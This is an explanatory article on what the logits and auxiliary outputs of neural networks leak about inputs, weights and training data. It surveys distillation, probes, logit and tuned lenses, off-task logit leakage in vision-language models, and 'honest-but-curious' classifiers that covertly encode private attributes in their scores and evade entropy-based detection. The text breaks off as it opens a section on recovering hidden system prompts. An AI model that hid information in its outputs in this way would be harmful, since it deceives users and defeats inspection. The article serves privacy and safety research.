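# What auxiliary outputs and unused logits reveal about a neural network

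## Logits, output heads and the meanings of hidden knowledge

Auxiliary outputs and unused logits are numbers that a neural network computes alongside its answer and that its users normally ignore. A network that recognises handwritten digits computes ten scores for every image, one per digit, but the user looks only at which is highest. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it scores every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The software adds one token to the text and usually discards the other scores.

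The ignored scores come from the same internal state as the answer, so they can carry information about the input, what the network learned in training, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). People who interpret or audit models want to read this information. Companies that sell access to a model but keep its internals secret have reason to worry that customers will read it too.

### Backbone and heads

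A network of this kind splits into two parts. The backbone is the stack of layers that all outputs share. It turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, the hidden state. An output head is the last linear layer, which turns the hidden state into logits, the raw scores for the possible outputs. "Linear" means that each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, write a network with two heads as

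$$z = W_z\, g(x), \qquad h = W_h\, g(x)$$

where $W_z$ holds the weights of the task head and $z$ is, say, the ten digit scores. The second head, $W_h$, is an auxiliary head: an extra one that plays no part in the task. The two heads have no weights in common, so everything that links $h$ to $z$ runs through $g(x)$.

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

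$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value flattens the distribution. The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of $p_i$. Softmax preserves the differences between logits and loses only their common offset. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and at $T = 1$ the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits.

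How many of these numbers a person sees depends on their access. With white-box access, a person has the weights and can read the activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs. With grey-box access, they see output scores but neither weights nor activations, and often only the scores of the top-k, the k highest-scoring tokens. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple, 2026) reports that many commercial interfaces, including those of Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models, expose the top 20. The serving software vLLM lets the operator choose how many to expose. Other users see only text, but they can estimate the probabilities of common tokens by sending the same prompt a thousand times and counting how often each token appears. This is impractical for a token with a probability of one in a billion.

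An output can be "unused" in different senses. The mildest case is the runner-up, a token or class that scored lower than the one chosen. When a digit classifier answers 2, its scores for 3 and 7 are still relevant to the question, and training shaped them for this purpose. An off-task logit is a score for something that could not answer the question, such as "blue" when the answer must be yes or no. Training shaped that score too, but for other questions. An auxiliary head may not have been trained at all. In that case, its weights keep their random initial values, and its outputs change only because training changes the backbone beneath it.

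### A toy case and two limits

An example with a hidden state of just two numbers shows why a random head can output something of interest.

Suppose the hidden state is (2, −1). The task head returns the first number, 2, and an unused head returns the sum, 1. Subtracting the first output from the second gives −1, the hidden number that the task head doesn't use. The unused head's output doesn't need to have a meaning of its own. Any weighted sum with a nonzero weight on the second number would work, provided the observer knows the weights or has enough examples to estimate them. If the unused head had instead returned three times the first number, its output of 6 would have added no information.

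The same method works through a softmax. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens whose logits are the first hidden number, the sum of the two hidden numbers, and the second hidden number. If these logits are 2, 1 and −1, the log-probabilities are about −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35. An observer who knows the head can recover the hidden numbers from the gaps between log-probabilities, which equal the gaps between logits. The first logit minus the second is 1, and this gap is always minus the second hidden number, so that number is −1. The first logit minus the third is 3, and this gap is the first hidden number minus the second, so the first is 2.

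The third logit was redundant here because it always equals the second logit minus the first. In general, m linear readouts give at most m independent numbers about the hidden state, and fewer if some can be computed from the others. How much information each number carries depends on rounding and noise. The outputs are computed from the hidden state, so they cannot contain more information about the input than the hidden state does. If the backbone maps a red ball and a blue ball to the same hidden state, no head can distinguish them.

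The first limit hardly affects language models. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a hidden state of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *interpreting GPT* by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020). That gives about 31 logits for every number in the hidden state. Anyone who has the head's weights can therefore normally recover the final hidden state from the full list of logits. The same mismatch in size confines all of the model's logit vectors to a low-dimensional part of the available space, called the output subspace. The main loss of information comes when an interface returns only 20 scores.

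### Dark knowledge

The idea that a network's scores for the answers it doesn't choose are useful is older than today's language models. Its best-known early statement is in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, by three Google researchers, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015). The paper is about distillation, in which a small network, the student, learns to copy the outputs of a large network or a group of networks, the teacher. Its example is a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier gives the photograph only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. The correct label, "BMW", doesn't include this information, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean called "dark knowledge" in their slides, *Dark knowledge*. In a talk abstract quoted in FastML's *Geoff Hinton's dark knowledge*, Hinton went further and said that most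 of an ensemble's knowledge is "in the relative probabilities of extremely improbable wrong answers".

Probabilities of one in a million hardly affect the training loss, so a student trained to copy the teacher's ordinary softmax probabilities learns little from them. Hinton and colleagues therefore raised the softmax temperature $T$ in both networks. At a high temperature, if each network's logits average zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit $z_i$ is approximately $(z_i - v_i)/(NT^2)$, where $v_i$ is the teacher's logit and $N$ is the number of classes. Training then moves the student's logits toward the teacher's, and an error in the logit of a very unlikely class counts as much as an equal error in the logit of the most likely class.

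On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained on its own made 146. The small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened outputs at a temperature of 20. Soft outputs also helped in speech recognition, where a model trained on 3% of the data reached 44.5% accuracy with ordinary labels and 57.0% with a teacher's soft ones, compared with 58.9% for a model trained on all the data.

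Then the researchers removed every 3 from the images they showed the student. It made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of the errors occurred because the bias for 3, a constant that the network adds to that logit, was far too low. After the researchers raised it by 3.5, the student made 109 errors, 14 of them on threes, so it recognised 98.6% of the examples of a digit it had never seen in training. A student trained only on 7s and 8s had an error rate of 47.3% over all ten digits, which fell to 13.2% after a similar correction.

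The 98.6% figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the correction that worked best on the test set. But the student classified 877 of the 1,010 threes correctly without any correction, and a single constant can't teach a network the shape of a digit. The student learned the shape from the teacher's scores, which measured how much each 2, 5 and 8 resembled a 3. Together, tens of thousands of these scores describe a 3 fairly well.

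However, not every logit for a losing class is worth copying. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that training hardly constrains the most negative logits, so they could be mostly noise. When they shrank the student to 30 units per layer, moderate temperatures (2.5 to 4) worked better than high ones, which they took as a strong sign that ignoring the most negative logits can help.

The teacher's score for "3" was also a trained output, and the student copied it directly. In later work on subliminal learning, in which a student acquires an ability from outputs with no evident connection to it, the student learns only from the outputs of an untrained head.

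### Three claims that sound alike

"The outputs reveal hidden knowledge" can mean any of the following.

1. Someone can decode a property from the outputs. Given the scores behind a yes-or-no answer about a picture, an observer predicts, say, the size of an object. The test is accuracy on new inputs compared with guessing.
2. Someone can transfer an ability through the outputs. The student that recognises threes is a case of this. The test is to train a student and measure what it can do.
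3. The outputs identify the model. In the toy vocabulary, the third logit equals the second minus the first for every possible input. That regularity belongs to the head, and an observer who finds it has learned something about the weights.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. The toy regularity holds for hidden states of (2, −1) and (7, 4) alike, so finding it doesn't help identify the input. Information that can be decoded from the teacher's outputs also may not transfer to a student. Li and colleagues make this point with an equation for how one training step on the auxiliary outputs changes the student's task outputs. The teacher's outputs must contain the information, but the weight change from copying them must also move the student's task predictions in a useful direction, which depends on the backbone. A decoder can be any program, whereas a student has to learn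 through small adjustments to its own initial weights.

### Probes and lenses

Most evidence for the decoding claim comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a fixed network's activations or outputs. For instance, to test whether hidden states contain a word's grammatical role, a researcher collects hidden states for many labelled words, fits a linear classifier to some of them and scores it on the rest. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes did well even on networks with random weights, so a score above chance does not show that the network learned the property in training. A powerful probe can also memorise its training data. Hewitt and Liang check for this by giving each word a random label and training the probe again. If the probe still scores well, the score reflects the probe's own capacity. Linear probes tend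 to pass this check, while non-linear ones tend to fail it. Probes also detect only the properties that researchers choose to test for.

The logit lens needs no training and no list of properties. nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's own output head to the hidden states of earlier layers. This can work because each layer adds an update to a running vector instead of replacing it: $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$. The lens computes what the model would output if all the remaining updates were zero. In GPT-2, readings from the early layers were often nonsense or shallow guesses, while readings from the middle layers were often reasonable guesses at the next token, which later layers refined. One exception was a sentence that plainly called for a second "plasma", where the word became the top prediction only in the last few layers, although the network must have kept some trace of it all along.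 nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only some of what the network is doing.

The logit lens also fails outright on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that on BLOOM and the small OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often just the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's real ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large model from one family differ by 0.0068 bits. The paper's remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$, and applies the logit lens to $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$. The correction is trained to match the model's own final distribution, with no outside labels, so training does not reward it for learning facts that the model lacks.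 Belrose and colleagues also deleted the directions that most influenced the lens from the model, and found that these tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output too.

The Jacobian lens, a newer variant from the AI company Anthropic, replaces the later layers with their average effect on present and future outputs, measured over a thousand prompts (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). It gives readable results in earlier layers than the logit lens does, but its basic form covers only concepts that fit in a single token. The reviewer in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* expects it to be useful for generating hypotheses but to produce many false positives. All of these lenses require white-box access. A customer with grey-box access sees only the last layer's scores, but can train a probe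 on those.

### Present is not the same as used

In the toy case, a probe for the second hidden number would be perfect, but the task head doesn't use that number. Changing it from −1 to 50 would leave the task output at 2. A probe cannot detect whether the task head uses the information, because probing doesn't involve the computation that leads to the answer.

Intervening on a model's hidden states can show whether it uses the information a probe reads from them. Among the experiments that Belinkov reviews, Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech from a language model's hidden states and measured how much worse it got at predicting words. Erasing properties that probes read easily did not always make it much worse. By contrast, when Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust the hidden states, the model did better on sentences that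 test agreement. Because results vary by property, each one needs its own experiment.

It can even vary with the question. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* describes a neat case of this.

In that 2026 paper, the researchers showed a Canadian flag to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text, and replaced the "Canada" part of its internal state with "Australia". After a narrow replacement, the model named the country as Australia but still gave the capital as Ottawa. After a broader one, along 25 directions, it gave the capital as Canberra. In a reverse test, they copied the country components into a run on a blank grey image. The largest version of this test recovered about 85% of the capitals, but the components were both sufficient and necessary for the right answer in only 15% of cases, so the model evidently had other routes to the capital.

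"Hidden knowledge" also has a narrower technical sense. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) measures a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing correct answers with plausible wrong ones and counting how often a scoring method ranks the correct one higher. External methods may use only the model's token probabilities, while internal methods may use its hidden states. The paper defines knowledge as hidden when an internal method beats every external one. Anything computable from the output probabilities therefore counts as expressed, even if no user has seen it.

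"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three open models on about 1,700 factual questions, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. It compared a linear probe on the hidden states with three external methods, which scored an answer by its probability, by its probability adjusted for length, or by the probability of "True" when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct. The probe beat the external methods by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Each external method reduces the output to a single number, so a probe trained on a few dozen logits at once would have more information and might close part of the gap.

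## What off-task logits reveal about the input

Fedzechkina and colleagues trained probes of this kind on two to several hundred logits at a time. They wanted to know how much a model's scores reveal about a picture when the user has asked about something else.

The experiments used three open vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B, which take an image and text and reply in text. Each model received a picture and the question "Is there a (category) in the image? Reply in one word". The user needs only a yes or a no, so anything else a probe can extract from the scores for the first token of the reply is information the task doesn't require.

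The pictures came from two collections. CLEVR consists of computer-generated scenes with three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. The researchers asked about every object in 2,400 scenes, which gave 15,600 questions with the answer yes, and added as many about objects that were not there. They described each object by its shape plus the fewest adjectives that singled it out, such as "yellow sphere" or "gray rubber cube". The second collection, MSCOCO, contains everyday photographs labelled with 80 categories such as "cat" and "bicycle". For questions with the answer no, the researchers picked the absent category that most often accompanies the one in the photograph.

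They also made copies of the images damaged with Gaussian noise, a glass-like blur or motion blur at increasing strengths. Noise is a useful comparison because it should affect the answer, and it did. On about 1,000 MSCOCO image-object pairs, LLaVA's average probability of "yes" fell from 0.837 on clean images to 0.031 under the heaviest Gaussian noise. On CLEVR, the models switched to "no" on damaged images, so their accuracy for objects that were present fell toward zero rather than 50%.

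### Which scores the probes received

For the first token of each reply, the researchers recorded the final logits, along with the hidden state and the tuned lens's estimate of the "yes" and "no" scores at every layer. They counted logits in multiples of the number of layers (33 to 41, depending on the model). This makes the comparison with the tuned lens fair, because following two tokens through all the layers produces two numbers per layer.

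The researchers ranked tokens by the highest score each one reached on the training set and kept the first k. A probe on "the top 40 logits" therefore always receives scores for the same 40 tokens, many of which may score poorly on a given picture. The first two are "Yes" and "No". An interface that exposes the top 20 instead returns the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each request. To imitate one, the researchers replaced every score outside a request's own top 20 with the lowest score in that top 20, which is the highest value the hidden score could have had.

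Nearly all the probes were linear, including every probe on the final logits. The researchers put all the questions about a picture, and all its noisy copies, in either the training data or the test data, never both, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a scene from training.

### Colour, size and an unmentioned person

The results for Qwen on CLEVR show the pattern. Accuracy is balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, so always guessing "red" scores 0.12 on eight colours. The last column gives the average error in counting the other objects in the scene (lower is better).

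| What the probe received | Target's colour | Target's size | Error in counting other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance level) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 logits, "Yes" and "No" | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| All spellings of yes and no (about 10–13 logits) | 0.36 | 0.65 | 1.67 |
| As many logits as layers | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| Twice as many logits as layers | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| 15 times as many logits as layers | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
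| Best hidden layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| As many logits as layers, only the top 20 visible | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.67 |
| 15 times as many logits as layers, only the top 20 visible | 0.48 | 0.67 | 1.55 |

The two logits that decide the answer reveal almost nothing about colour, but a few dozen logits reveal as much about it as the best hidden layer does, to within a hundredth. Recovering size requires more logits, and recovering the number of other objects requires still more.

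On MSCOCO, the researchers used a probe to predict whether a photograph contained a person, based only on the model's logits for questions about other things. About half of the photographs contain a person. With Qwen's "Yes" and "No" logits, the probe scored 0.50, no better than chance. With twice as many logits as layers it scored 0.73, and with 13 times as many it scored 0.92, close to the 0.94 from the best hidden layer. LLaVA and Llama reached 0.92 and 0.90 with their largest sets of logits.

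These figures assume that the observer can see the score of every token on the list. When only the top 20 were visible, Qwen's accuracy on the person fell to between 0.52 and 0.58, depending on the length of the list, which is close to useless. Its accuracy on colour fell to between 0.37 and 0.48, still three or four times the chance level. The abstract's warning about "easily accessible" top logits is therefore well supported for operators who expose hundreds of scores, but only partly supported for those who expose 20.

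A probe doesn't need much training data. On the two CLEVR properties tested, probes beat chance after about 100 queries, even with only the top 20 scores visible, and stopped improving much after about 5,000. Anyone who can query the model can produce this data by sending pictures whose contents they already know.

The comparison with the tuned lens is less clear than the study's summary suggests. A linear probe on the lens's "yes" and "no" estimates from every layer detected a person with 0.75 accuracy, about the same as the 0.73 from an equal number of final logits. For colour, the final logits did much better, at 0.85 against 0.62. But when the researchers replaced the linear probe on the lens estimates with a small convolutional network, accuracy at detecting a person rose to 0.90. Someone with white-box access and a better decoder would therefore still have the advantage, at least in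 detecting a person.

The study also reports that the top two logits predict the noise "with high accuracy", but its results are weaker than that suggests. For Qwen on CLEVR, the two-logit probe estimated the noise level with a squared error of 0.78, against a baseline of 1.00, and identified the type of noise with an accuracy of 0.37, where chance is 0.33. These weak results make sense because a low score for "Yes" can mean either that noise hid the object or that the object was never there. Including the other spellings of yes and no reduced the error to 0.10.

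### Why the surplus survives

A network that answers yes or no could in principle discard everything else. The information bottleneck principle, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000, treats this as the ideal. A good representation $z$ of an input $x$ keeps what helps to predict the target $y$ and drops the rest. A common way to write this is to choose $z$ so as to maximise

$$I(z;y) - \beta\, I(z;x)$$

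where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly to penalise the storage of anything about the input. For a question with two possible answers, one bit about the picture would be enough.

Tishby and others proposed in 2015 and 2017 that deep networks move toward this ideal on their own during training, layer by layer. Fedzechkina and colleagues cite later work showing that networks don't necessarily do this, and give two reasons to expect the opposite in a language model.

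One reason off-task information survives is the residual connection, the additive design that also makes the logit lens possible. If an early layer writes the colour of a sphere into the running vector, the colour stays there even if later layers ignore it. To remove it, a later layer would have to compute the colour again and subtract it, which training on a yes-or-no question does not reward.

The other reason is that a general-purpose model has no single target. The principle defines waste relative to a known $y$, but the same network has to write captions and answer any question about a picture, including follow-ups. After "Is there a sphere?" the user may well ask what colour it is. A model that discarded the colour after the first reply would gain nothing and might answer the second question worse.

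Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformer language models, the standard kind, map different texts to different hidden states, and that training preserves this property. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models, found no two inputs with the same representation, and built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from the activations. These results make it less surprising that information survives so far into the network. However, the proof covers text, not photographs, and it doesn't show which facts will be easy to extract, because two hidden states can differ by an amount too small for a linear probe to use.

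The final step, from hidden state to logits, is the general case of the earlier three-token example. Let $w_i$ be the weights that the output head uses for token $i$, and choose any token $r$ as a reference. Then

$$\log p_i - \log p_r = (w_i - w_r)\cdot h$$

so every gap between two log-probabilities is one linear measurement of the final hidden state $h$. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), a paper on recovering prompts, uses this fact to compress a model's outputs. If the hidden state has $D$ numbers, then $D$ such gaps form a vector $a = Ah$, where $A$ is a fixed matrix. As long as $A$ is invertible, which is easy to arrange, the gaps contain everything that the final hidden state does. A linear probe loses nothing either, because a probe with weights $v$ on $h$ gives the same result as one with weights $vA^{-1}$ on $a$.

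This is why the accuracies in the table climb toward the level of the hidden state as logits are added. It doesn't explain why colour can be predicted from only a few dozen logits when the hidden state has thousands of numbers. However, each token on the list scored highly for at least one picture, so the tokens are not a random sample, and some may be colour words or other words that describe the scene.

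### How much comes from the picture

Some of the information the probes found was already in the question. Every CLEVR question includes the target's shape, so the probes' perfect accuracy on shape is no evidence that the logits reveal anything about the image. Colour was in only some of the questions. About 73% of all questions have one adjective, as in "yellow sphere", and that adjective would often have stated the colour.

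Fedzechkina and colleagues dealt with this by separating questions that mentioned a property from those that did not. Probes did better on mentioned properties, but they also beat chance on unmentioned ones, even when given only the logits for the various spellings of yes and no. They reached high accuracy with half as many logits as the model has layers. So when the question is "Is there a blue cylinder in the image?", the logits contain some information about the cylinder's size, which must come from the image.

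The wording could still help a probe indirectly. Because each description uses as few adjectives as possible, "gray rubber cube" appears in a question with the answer yes only if the scene also contains another gray cube and another rubber cube. Longer descriptions therefore tend to accompany crowded scenes, and a probe that counts the other objects could use this pattern without any information from the image. The study compares its probes with chance, but a probe that saw only the question's text would have been a stricter baseline.

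In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on all the first-token logits of seven vision-language models (32,000 numbers per reply for LLaVA) to detect three kinds of bad question: questions that the picture could not answer, jailbreaks (attempts to get harmful content out of the model) and deceptive questions, such as "What are the three cats doing?" about a picture of two cats. On LLaVA, the probes were right 83.3% of the time for unanswerable questions, 90.1% for jailbreaks and 92.4% for deceptive questions.

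The researchers then trained the same kind of classifier on the question text alone, as encoded by CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. It scored 71.9%, 89.8% and 84.8%. On jailbreaks, the text was almost as good as LLaVA's logits. The text classifier also did surprisingly well on deceptive questions, even though nobody can tell that "three cats" is wrong without seeing the picture. Zhao and colleagues concluded that their datasets were biased. The jailbreak prompts, for instance, contained telltale words such as "discreetly". On deceptive questions, the logits classifier scored about eight points higher than the text classifier, which is better evidence that the logits combined the text with the image, although LLaVA may just understand the text better than CLIP does.

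Their work also shows that some information gets lost. They asked LLaVA to name the main object in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. LLaVA's written answers were right 57.1% of the time, while a classifier trained on its first-token logits, with 16 examples per class, was right 67.6% of the time. CLIP, whose image encoder LLaVA uses, scored 76.2% with no such training. The signal for spotting bad questions also weakened over the next few tokens of a reply, perhaps because the answer was already determined by then.

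### The background is harder to read

The results in the table's last column weaken any claim that off-task logits expose a whole image. When the probe was given as many logits as there are layers, its average error in counting the other objects was 1.51, not much better than the baseline's 2.00. When it was given only the top 20 scores, the error was between 1.55 and 1.67, regardless of the length of the token list.

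For the colours, sizes, materials and shapes of the other objects, the probe predicted whether at least one of them had a given property. On two of these four properties, Qwen's logits never scored above 0.51, where chance is 0.50, even with 15 times as many logits as layers. The best hidden layer did only a little better, at 0.67 and 0.65, which hardly fits the study's description of the hidden states as an "oracle" for everything in the scene. The low scores may be partly due to unbalanced labels. In a scene with nine other objects, at least one is almost certain to be made of rubber, so there are few examples in which none is.

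The logits therefore mainly leak information about the object that the user asked about, along with large features of the scene such as the presence of a person. Even the person is not entirely irrelevant to the question. In real photographs, a person makes a skateboard or a handbag more likely, so registering the person can help a model detect these objects. LLaVA clearly used the surroundings in this way. Its average probability of "yes" was 0.085 when strong Gaussian noise covered the whole image, but 0.347 when the same noise covered only the object.

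### Available to the probe, unused in the answer

Fedzechkina and colleagues acknowledge that their probes cannot show whether the model uses the information, and their data suggests that in one case it did not. A probe on the "Yes" and "No" logits could not detect whether a person was in the photograph, while a probe on several hundred other logits detected it clearly. If the person's presence had consistently pushed the model toward one answer, the first probe should have picked up some trace of it.

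Whether the model used the information that its off-task logits reveal matters for some purposes, but hardly for privacy. Someone who can tell from the scores that a photograph shows a person learns this whether or not the model used that information. Who could do this depends on how the model is deployed.

What a model's scores reveal about its input matters for fairness. The researchers describe the colours and materials of their objects as stand-ins for sensitive attributes such as race and gender, and propose testing whether models whose scores reveal such attributes also give biased answers. That test is necessary because a model's scores can reveal an attribute without its answers being biased. The researchers also suggest that leaked attributes explain how distilled models inherit their teachers' biases, but they trained no student models, so they have only shown that the attributes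 can be decoded from the scores.

### Overlearning

Well before vision-language models were common, researchers had noticed that networks learn more than their task requires. Song and Shmatikov (2019) named this "overlearning" in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They trained small networks on simple tasks and then trained a second network to infer something else from the last hidden layer.

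Song and Shmatikov trained a model to classify faces as male or female. A second network used the output of the model's last hidden layer to identify the person's race with 62.2% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common race. Gender and race were almost uncorrelated in this dataset, so the second network was not simply inferring race from gender. In an attack on a gender classifier trained on another set of faces, the second network picked the right person out of 500 in 33.7% of cases, compared with 1.4% for guessing. When they trained the first classifier on faces of a single race, its hidden layer still revealed the race of new faces with 61% to 62% accuracy. The features that separate male from female faces apparently also separate races, even in a network trained on only one race.

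They then tried to remove the unwanted information with adversarial censoring, which trains the network against an opponent that tries to infer the sensitive attribute and penalises the network when the opponent succeeds. This cut the accuracy of inferring race from 62.2% to 53.3% and barely affected the main task. But an attacker who learned to translate the censored representation back into an uncensored one raised the accuracy to 59.4%. On a task with tweets, censoring cut main-task accuracy from 76.2% to 58.0% and still left the author's identity far easier to infer than by guessing. Censoring also can't protect an attribute that nobody thought of, because it requires a list of the attributes to hide and examples of each in the training data.

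All of these attacks read a hidden layer, so they are relevant when a company splits a model between a phone and a server and sends the hidden state between them. They do not establish whether the outputs also leak information about the input.

### Honest-but-curious classifiers

*Honest-but-Curious Nets* (Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, 2021) considers a scenario in which a company supplies a classifier that runs on the user's device, and the user sends back only the scores for the agreed task. Cryptographers call a party "honest but curious" if it follows a protocol but tries to learn as much as possible from whatever it receives. The paper applies the term to classifiers that do their stated job but also encode private information in the scores.

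They first trained an ordinary smile detector on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and tried to infer other attributes from its two raw scores. They could tell whether the person was labelled male 68.2% of the time, but always guessing "not male" would be right for 66.7% of the training photographs. They could tell whether the mouth was open 79.6% of the time, but the true smile label alone predicts this 77.5% of the time in the training data. The ordinary two-way classifier therefore revealed very little beyond what correlates with smiling.

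This agrees with the Apple result, where the "Yes" and "No" logits revealed almost nothing about colour. The accidental leak grows with the number of outputs, and a language model has tens of thousands. When Malekzadeh and colleagues trained ordinary age classifiers on another set of faces, an attacker could distinguish white from non-white people with 62.4% accuracy if the classifier had two age groups and 67.0% if it had five. Some of this accuracy may again be due to correlation.

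A single output is enough for deliberate encoding. The simplest version uses two hidden classifiers, one for smiling and one for the private attribute, each returning 0 or 1. The company multiplies the first by 0.8 and the second by 0.2 and adds them, so the output is 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1. Anything above 0.5 means a smile, and the exact value also reveals the private attribute. But a user who inspected the model would notice the second classifier, so the researchers looked for ways to train a single, ordinary-looking network to do the same.

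Their first method hides the attribute in the classifier's confidence. For a target $y$ (smiling), a private attribute $s$ that is 0 or 1, and output probabilities $\hat y$, the network minimises

$$\beta^y H_y(\hat y) + \beta^s\left(\mathbb{1}_{s=0} - \mathbb{1}_{s=1}\right) H(\hat y)$$

The first term is the usual training loss for predicting whether the person is smiling. In the second term, $H(\hat y)$ is the entropy of the output, which is lower when the network is more confident. The sign in the bracket flips with the private attribute, so training makes the network more confident about people with $s=0$ and less confident about people with $s=1$. Two users might receive smile probabilities of 95% and 75%. Both get the answer "smiling", but the company knows which confidence threshold separates the two groups, so it learns which user has the attribute.

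The second method also handles attributes with more than two values. It trains the classifier together with a decoder that only the company has, and minimises

$$\beta^x H(\hat y) + \beta^y H(y \mid \hat y) + \beta^s H(s \mid \hat y)$$

Here $H(s \mid \hat y)$ is the uncertainty about $s$ that remains once the output is known, and the decoder's error is an estimate of it. The objective is the information bottleneck with a second target added. The output should carry as little information as possible while still determining both the smile and the secret.

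Both methods worked. With access to the two raw scores, the second method produced a smile detector that was 92.4% accurate, compared with 92.2% for the ordinary one. Its scores also revealed whether the person was labelled male with 97.2% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for a network trained only on that attribute. When the company received only the smile probability, the confidence method still achieved 91.7% accuracy on smiles and 94.2% on the private attribute.

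An attribute's correlation with the official task mattered much less here than it had for the ordinary classifier. Accuracy was limited mainly by how hard the attribute is to detect in a photograph. The smile detector's scores revealed wavy hair with 76.7% accuracy, while a dedicated classifier reached only 77.3%.

The researchers tried some obvious ways to detect or disable such a model. Its outputs tend to have higher entropy, since they carry more information. In one test, an ordinary classifier that sorted faces into three age groups had an average output entropy of 0.48 bits, and a curious one that also encoded race in three categories had 0.63. But raising the weight on the first term of the loss reduced the curious classifier's entropy to 0.36 bits, below the ordinary one's, and its raw scores still revealed race with 82.0% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for the ordinary classifier.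 Pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, was not a reliable defence either.

Retraining a network may not stop its outputs from revealing other attributes of the input. In another experiment, a user distilled the company's smile detector into a smaller network, using their own unlabelled photographs. The original's outputs revealed the "male" label with 92.7% accuracy, and the copy's with 91.6%. The copy learned to encode this attribute even though it was trained only to match the original's probabilities for smiling.

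### From one attribute to the whole picture

These attacks require the company to choose the private attribute before training. *Vicious Classifiers* (Malekzadeh and Gündüz, 2022) removes this requirement by replacing the attribute decoder with a network trained to reconstruct the entire input from the scores. The classifier's loss is a weighted sum of its classification error and the reconstruction error.

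One measure of the reconstructions was structural similarity, which scores how alike two images are, with 1 for identical images. With handwritten digits, ten logits were enough for a similarity of 0.92, and the classifier's accuracy barely changed, from 99.54% to 99.53%. Small colour photographs in ten classes came out much worse, at about 0.4. More outputs helped, and with 200 classes of photographs the similarity reached 0.69, but accuracy fell from 47.0% to 42.7%, a drop that a user might notice.

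Sending probabilities instead of raw logits made the attack harder. For digits, with equal weights on the two errors, the similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.68. The softmax loses only a constant shared by all the logits, so the drop probably occurred because the decoder received probabilities rather than their logarithms, and one in a million and one in a billion are almost identical as inputs. Rounding the scores would discard information that is otherwise only hard to use.

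Malekzadeh and Gündüz also proposed a way to detect such a classifier. A network trained only for its stated task should end up close to the best solution for that task, while one trained with a second objective is probably further away. A user with a small set of labelled examples can estimate this distance without seeing the model's weights. The method gives only a likelihood, and a badly trained classifier with no second objective could also look suspicious.

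## What next-token probabilities reveal about prompts and training data

The probabilities that an ordinary language model computes for its next token contain enough information about the preceding text that a second model can often reconstruct it, sometimes word for word. The language model needs no special training for this, whereas reconstructing an image from a handful of scores required a classifier trained for that purpose.

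Given the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, a language model computes a vector $v = p(x_{T+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_T)$, with one probability for every token in its vocabulary. Language model inversion means recovering the input tokens from $v$. It matters when an observer can see the output but not the whole input. For example, companies often place a system message, a set of instructions that users don't see, before every conversation.

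### Why the distribution narrows down the prompt

A prompt takes far fewer bits to store than the hidden state from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token takes about 15 bits and a 64-token prompt takes at most 960. The model's final hidden state has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, and the full list of probabilities is normally enough to determine it.

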